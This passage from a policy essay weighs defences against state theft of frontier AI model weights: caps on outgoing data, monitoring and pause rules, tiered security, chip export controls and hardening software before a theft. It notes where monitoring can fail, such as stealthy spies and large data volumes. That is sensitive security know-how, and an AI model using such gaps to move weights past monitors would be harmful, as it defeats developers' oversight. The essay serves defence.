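A strict cap on outgoing data is therefore worth a lot, unless thieves can compress frontier models as well as researchers have compressed small ones. If they can, the developer could tighten the cap another sixteenfold, but its own researchers would have even less room to move their results.

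A quick response matters most when the transfer is short. OpenAI wants its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour by a model. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That would make R very short, but we can infer little from it about D for a spy who takes care not to trigger the system. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a think tank's review of existing standards, notes that ordinary monitoring methods may not cope with the volume of data in AI data centres. It adds that stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

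Thiergart and colleagues would set the cap so low that stealing the weights is infeasible "within acceptable time scales", even if nobody notices the thief. A reasonable time scale would be how long the rival needs to catch up on its own. If copying the weights takes twenty months and the rival can build an equivalent model in seven, the theft is pointless. Thiergart and colleagues assume, however, that the weights are much larger than the data researchers need to send out. Where that isn't true, the developer needs some other control.

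### Responding after the copy is gone

Once a thief has the whole model, nobody can recover every copy, so a response can only limit what follows. The developer can remove the intruder before finishing its next model, repair software that the stolen model might be used to attack, and warn its government that the lead is smaller than it looks. The warning may be the most important, because a developer that doesn't know about the theft might slow down to do safety work because it is counting on a lead it has already lost.

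Schwartau's rule still applies at this stage, with the adaptation time in place of P. If the thief needs a month to get the model working and the victim takes a month to discover the theft, as Dean expects for a theft like the one in *AI 2027*, the victim has no time left to prepare. Detecting the theft sooner would help, even if it was too late to stop the transfer.

### Protecting only the most capable models

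Brundage would reserve the strictest security for the weights of the most capable models and let developers adjust the balance between security and convenience for each model. He also wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better tools, such as chips that keep a model encrypted except while running it.

Limiting the strictest security to the most capable models answers much of the objection that security uses up the developer's lead. If a quarter of a developer's research involves protected models, and security slows that part by 20%, research as a whole slows by only 5%. This approach also puts the strongest defences around the model a patient thief is waiting for. But the time saved may disappear when it matters most, because researchers will want to use the most capable model for nearly everything.

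Another difficulty is that a developer protecting only some models needs to have secure systems ready before it knows which models need them. OpenAI applies its strictest controls to work involving Astra and to anything related to hacking. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have crossed the company's critical threshold for hacking, and eleven days later a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while staff moved them to more secure systems.

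Under Brundage's proposal, rivals would still need only a short time to catch up. If they can build an equivalent within three months, even perfect security for the best model gains very little.

### Limiting the chips that run models

Greenblatt expects that if very capable AI arrives soon, developers' security will be too weak to stop China from stealing key early models. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he therefore wants export controls to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. Such controls answer the objections about lasting footholds and patient thieves, because a shortage of chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, no matter how or when it got the file. They also don't slow down the developer's researchers.

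*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to expect such controls to work. If models come to need far more computing power for each answer, running a stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would cost much more than it cost to train.

Chip limits do much less against misuse, since a terrorist group may need only a few answers from a model. They also don't remove a rival's fear of falling behind, and could increase it, because the rival would be short of chips as well as models. Greenblatt wants both chip limits and strong security.

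### Preparing for the theft

A commenter who used to work in formal security was more pessimistic in an online exchange with Greenblatt, doubting that anyone could protect a file in regular use from a top-priority state operation for two years. In their experience, clients who heard what strong security required refused, installed something far weaker and pretended it was equivalent. They thought adequate security would practically shut a developer down and leave the field to less careful companies. They preferred to reduce the harm after a theft, but doubted that developers would do this either, because it would first require developers to admit that their defences would probably fail.

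That last doubt now looks too strong. Anthropic's Project Glasswing repaired critical software before Mythos 5 became generally available, and those repairs would also help defend against a stolen copy. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan*, from April 2026, says that advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American companies for long, and calls for wider access to defensive tools. Still, a company can more easily say that competitors will catch up than that spies will take its weights, and neither effort sets out what to do when a developer learns that a state has its model.

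Preparing for theft answers more of the objections than the other two proposals, at least where misuse is concerned. Repaired software is safer whether an attacker stole the model, distilled it or downloaded an equivalent, and repairing it makes sense whether the attacker has many chips or few. But preparation does almost nothing about a state that uses a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, because no fix comparable to a software patch protects against a rival's progress.

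These preparations also take time. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that limits on models and chips may give defenders time to adapt, although the limits are unlikely to be complete or to last. A six-month delay is worth much more to a government that spends it repairing power grids and hospital networks than to one that waits to see whether the theft happens.
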